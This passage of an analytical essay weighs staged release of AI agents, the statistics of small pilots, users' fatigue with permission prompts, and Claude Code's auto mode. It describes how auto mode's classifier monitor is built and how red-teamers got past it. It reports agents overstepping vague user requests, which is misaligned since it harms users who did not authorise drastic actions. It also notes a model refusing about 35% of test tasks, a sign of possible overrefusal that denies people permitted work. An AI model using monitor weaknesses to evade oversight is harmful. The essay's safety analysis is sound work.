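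Independent testers had more trouble checking Anthropic's models than government researchers did. Researchers from the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found them extremely strong. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks in one test of agents. The ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its verified test because Anthropic kept users' questions for 30 days, which would have exposed the foundation's private questions. These independent testers were measuring ability, not safety, so their trouble partly suggests that the safeguards were working. But nobody outside the chosen group could test Mythos 5 at all, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* says access to the next version is still limited to a small set of vetted organisations.

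*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral board decide who gets early access, so that testers don't depend on the developer's goodwill or fear losing access if they publish unflattering results.

### What a pilot of 1,000 people can show

Suppose 1,000 people use an agent for a month and nobody has anything stolen. If each person's chance of a theft is p, the chance of seeing no thefts is (1 − p)^1000, which falls to 5% when p is 0.3%. The result is therefore compatible with a true rate of up to 0.3%, at 95% confidence. Dividing three by the number of people in the pilot gives approximately the same limit. Among 3 million users, roughly the number that Li and colleagues report for OpenClaw, 0.3% is 9,000 people a month.

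A pilot is good at finding common problems and poor at finding rare ones, even when the rare ones would hurt thousands of people after a full release:

| True rate per user | Victims among 3 million | Chance that a pilot of 1,000 sees at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30,000 | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 63% |
| 0.01% | 300 | 10% |

To rule out a rate above 0.01% with the same confidence, a developer would need a pilot of 30,000 people with no incidents. This assumes people notice every theft. If victims notice only one in ten, a pilot of 1,000 people with no reported thefts could still miss a rate of up to 3%, or 90,000 people among 3 million.

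A pilot also takes place before most attackers have a reason to target the agent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker emails a million addresses chosen at random from a billion, and 1% of the agents that read the message obey it. If 1,000 people have the agent, about one of them gets the email, and there is a 99% chance that nobody is robbed. If 3 million people have it, about 3,000 get the email and 30 are robbed, though the agent is no weaker than before. A popular agent would also attract attackers who write messages specifically for it. Anthropic's pilot differed further from ordinary use because Anthropic asked for participants without sensitive setups.

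Developers therefore have to create the attacks themselves, as Anthropic did. A pilot is more useful for events that happen often without an attacker, such as an agent deleting the wrong file, a safeguard blocking harmless work, or a user clicking "approve" without reading.

### Why people approve nearly everything

Claude Code originally asked for permission before every file change and command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approved 93% of these requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that the rate had risen to 97% by August 2026.

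A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. If only five commands in 1,000 are dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.5%. To find out whether people were reading the prompts, Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the company replaced the text of one permission prompt with an obviously dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Only 143, or 13.6%, refused the command.

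The testers also got worse with repetition, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Researchers had suspected the same habituation with browser warnings, but this is a more direct measurement of it. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. But they also knew they were being watched, which usually makes people more careful.

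Approving a permission prompt is the easy choice in the middle of a task. A developer may face dozens or hundreds of prompts a day, nearly all for harmless commands, and each refusal interrupts the work. People pay more attention to questions about things they care about. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans it showed them for approval, though that could also be because a plan is easier to disagree with than a command.

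Many users also disable the prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions started with them switched off, and 62% of users had switched them off at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for commands. Among users of the command-line version, 43% had set a rule that let the agent run programs in a language such as Python without asking, which in practice lets it do nearly anything.

Asking for permission less often would probably help, but not enough, because the testers missed more than four in five dangerous commands even early in a session. A rare prompt would have to look different from the routine ones and explain what could go wrong, and the study didn't test that.

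### What replaced the prompts

Anthropic's replacement, auto mode, leaves most decisions to other models:

1. Software scans whatever the agent reads, such as a web page, and adds a warning if it looks like a prompt injection.
2. Harmless actions, such as reading a file or editing one inside the project, go ahead.
3. A classifier checks everything else against what the user asked for. It sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the web pages it has read, so neither can talk the classifier into a bad decision.
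4. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, a person takes over.

The classifier refused 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw. It did worse on real cases, missing 17% of the 52 occasions when Claude Code had gone beyond what an Anthropic employee wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. The usual mistake was to treat a vague request, such as "clean up the PR", as permission for something drastic. Anthropic said that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully.

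For everyone else, auto mode is probably an improvement. In Anthropic's comparison of sessions that its safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't asked for occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker than the experiment's, because users chose their own mode and may have used each for different work.

Two outside companies tested auto mode. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, found attacks that got past the classifier, and after Anthropic strengthened it, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against three of the newest Claude models. By the shortcut above, the true success rate could still be as high as 0.4% if every attempt was independent. If the ten runs of a scenario tend to turn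 out alike, there are effectively only 72 tests, and the rate could be as high as 4%. Anthropic commissioned the Trajectory Labs evaluation and benefits if agents run for longer without stopping, so a test by someone without ties to Anthropic would be useful.

Anthropic staged auto mode as well, starting with a preview for customers on the Team plan, according to its *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Auto mode became the default for individuals and small teams in August 2026, while larger organisations at first had to choose it. OpenClaw's developers also turned off approval prompts by default, in April, but they made the model that reviews commands optional, whereas Anthropic replaced the prompts with another check.

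### Who can stage an open-source agent

OpenClaw's developers couldn't have limited a pilot to 1,000 people, because anyone could copy the code. But cloud companies, add-on marketplaces, employers and event organisers can limit how fast they distribute an agent.

Cloud companies that offer one-click installation of AI agents control the settings and the number of customers who can use the offer. A company could start with 500 customers and scan their copies for open control panels and old versions. The company can easily detect these faults, unlike a stolen password, so a small pilot can measure them well. If none of the 500 copies had an open panel, the company could be fairly confident that fewer than 0.6% of later copies would, provided later customers used the same settings.

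An add-on marketplace could release each add-on in stages. Suppose a malicious add-on attracts 200 installations a day and is discovered after ten days, when it has reached 2,000 people. If the marketplace limited each add-on from a new author to 100 installations in its first two weeks, it would have reached only 100. An attacker could get around the limit by publishing under many names, or by uploading a harmless add-on and changing it later. To prevent such changes, the limit would have to cover updates too, which would delay security fixes.

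Employers can both widen and withdraw access to an agent. Murphy-Hill and colleagues describe how Microsoft gave Claude Code to particular divisions and individuals from late 2025 and changed the list as the programme developed. In spring 2026 it told most of them to move to Copilot CLI because their licences would end in about a month. Nothing suggests that security was the reason, but a company could use the same controls to pause an agent after an incident. It could also give a well-protected version first to the teams whose habits others copy. Like bans on OpenClaw, these measures don't stop employees from installing agents on their own.

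Event organisers are well placed to stage a release because they meet users in person. Tencent's trial for its own staff could have served as a first stage, but Zhong mentions no test that the trial had to pass before the public event five days later. An organiser could wait two weeks after a staff trial, check what had gone wrong on the staff's laptops, and change the settings before inviting anyone else.

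A programmer who downloads the code and adds nothing to it avoids all four controls. But people who need one-click installation or a volunteer's help are the least able to secure an agent themselves, so the controls reach many of those who most need them.

### What holding back costs

Delaying a release loses benefits even when it prevents harm. If agents help engineers complete 24% more code changes, as Microsoft's study estimates, every month of waiting loses some of that work. The loss may be greatest for people whom commercial products serve badly. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* points out that openly released models can help with languages that have too little text to train their own models. GPT-2's nine-month delay may have prevented harm or merely inconvenienced researchers, and the absence of known misuse is consistent with both. For agents, the delay can be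 much shorter. Fable 5 was unavailable for less than three weeks, and a cloud company could check 500 copies in a day.

Staging also tends to favour large companies. The organisations that first received Mythos Preview included Microsoft, Apple and Nvidia, and they got free credits as well as an early look at their own weaknesses. Smaller firms with the same weaknesses had to wait. The neutral board could help by reserving places for small firms and independent researchers. A wide selection of participants would also make the pilot a better guide to how the product will behave with ordinary users.

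The most serious objection to staged release and permission prompts is that people may install an unprotected agent if they can't get a protected one, or turn off the checks if the prompts are tiresome. When European banks couldn't get Mythos, the French company Mistral began developing its own model. The payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode partly because constant prompts were pushing its engineers to switch off the checks altogether.

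Whether making people wait for a safer agent reduces harm depends on how many switch to a substitute and how much more dangerous it is. Suppose 1,000 people want an agent whose protections aren't ready, and the available substitute is four times as dangerous. Making them wait reduces harm if fewer than 250 switch and increases it if more do. If the substitute is only twice as dangerous, the limit is 500. Nobody has published the share who switch for any agent, but a company with a waiting list could find out by asking people on it what they are using in the meantime.
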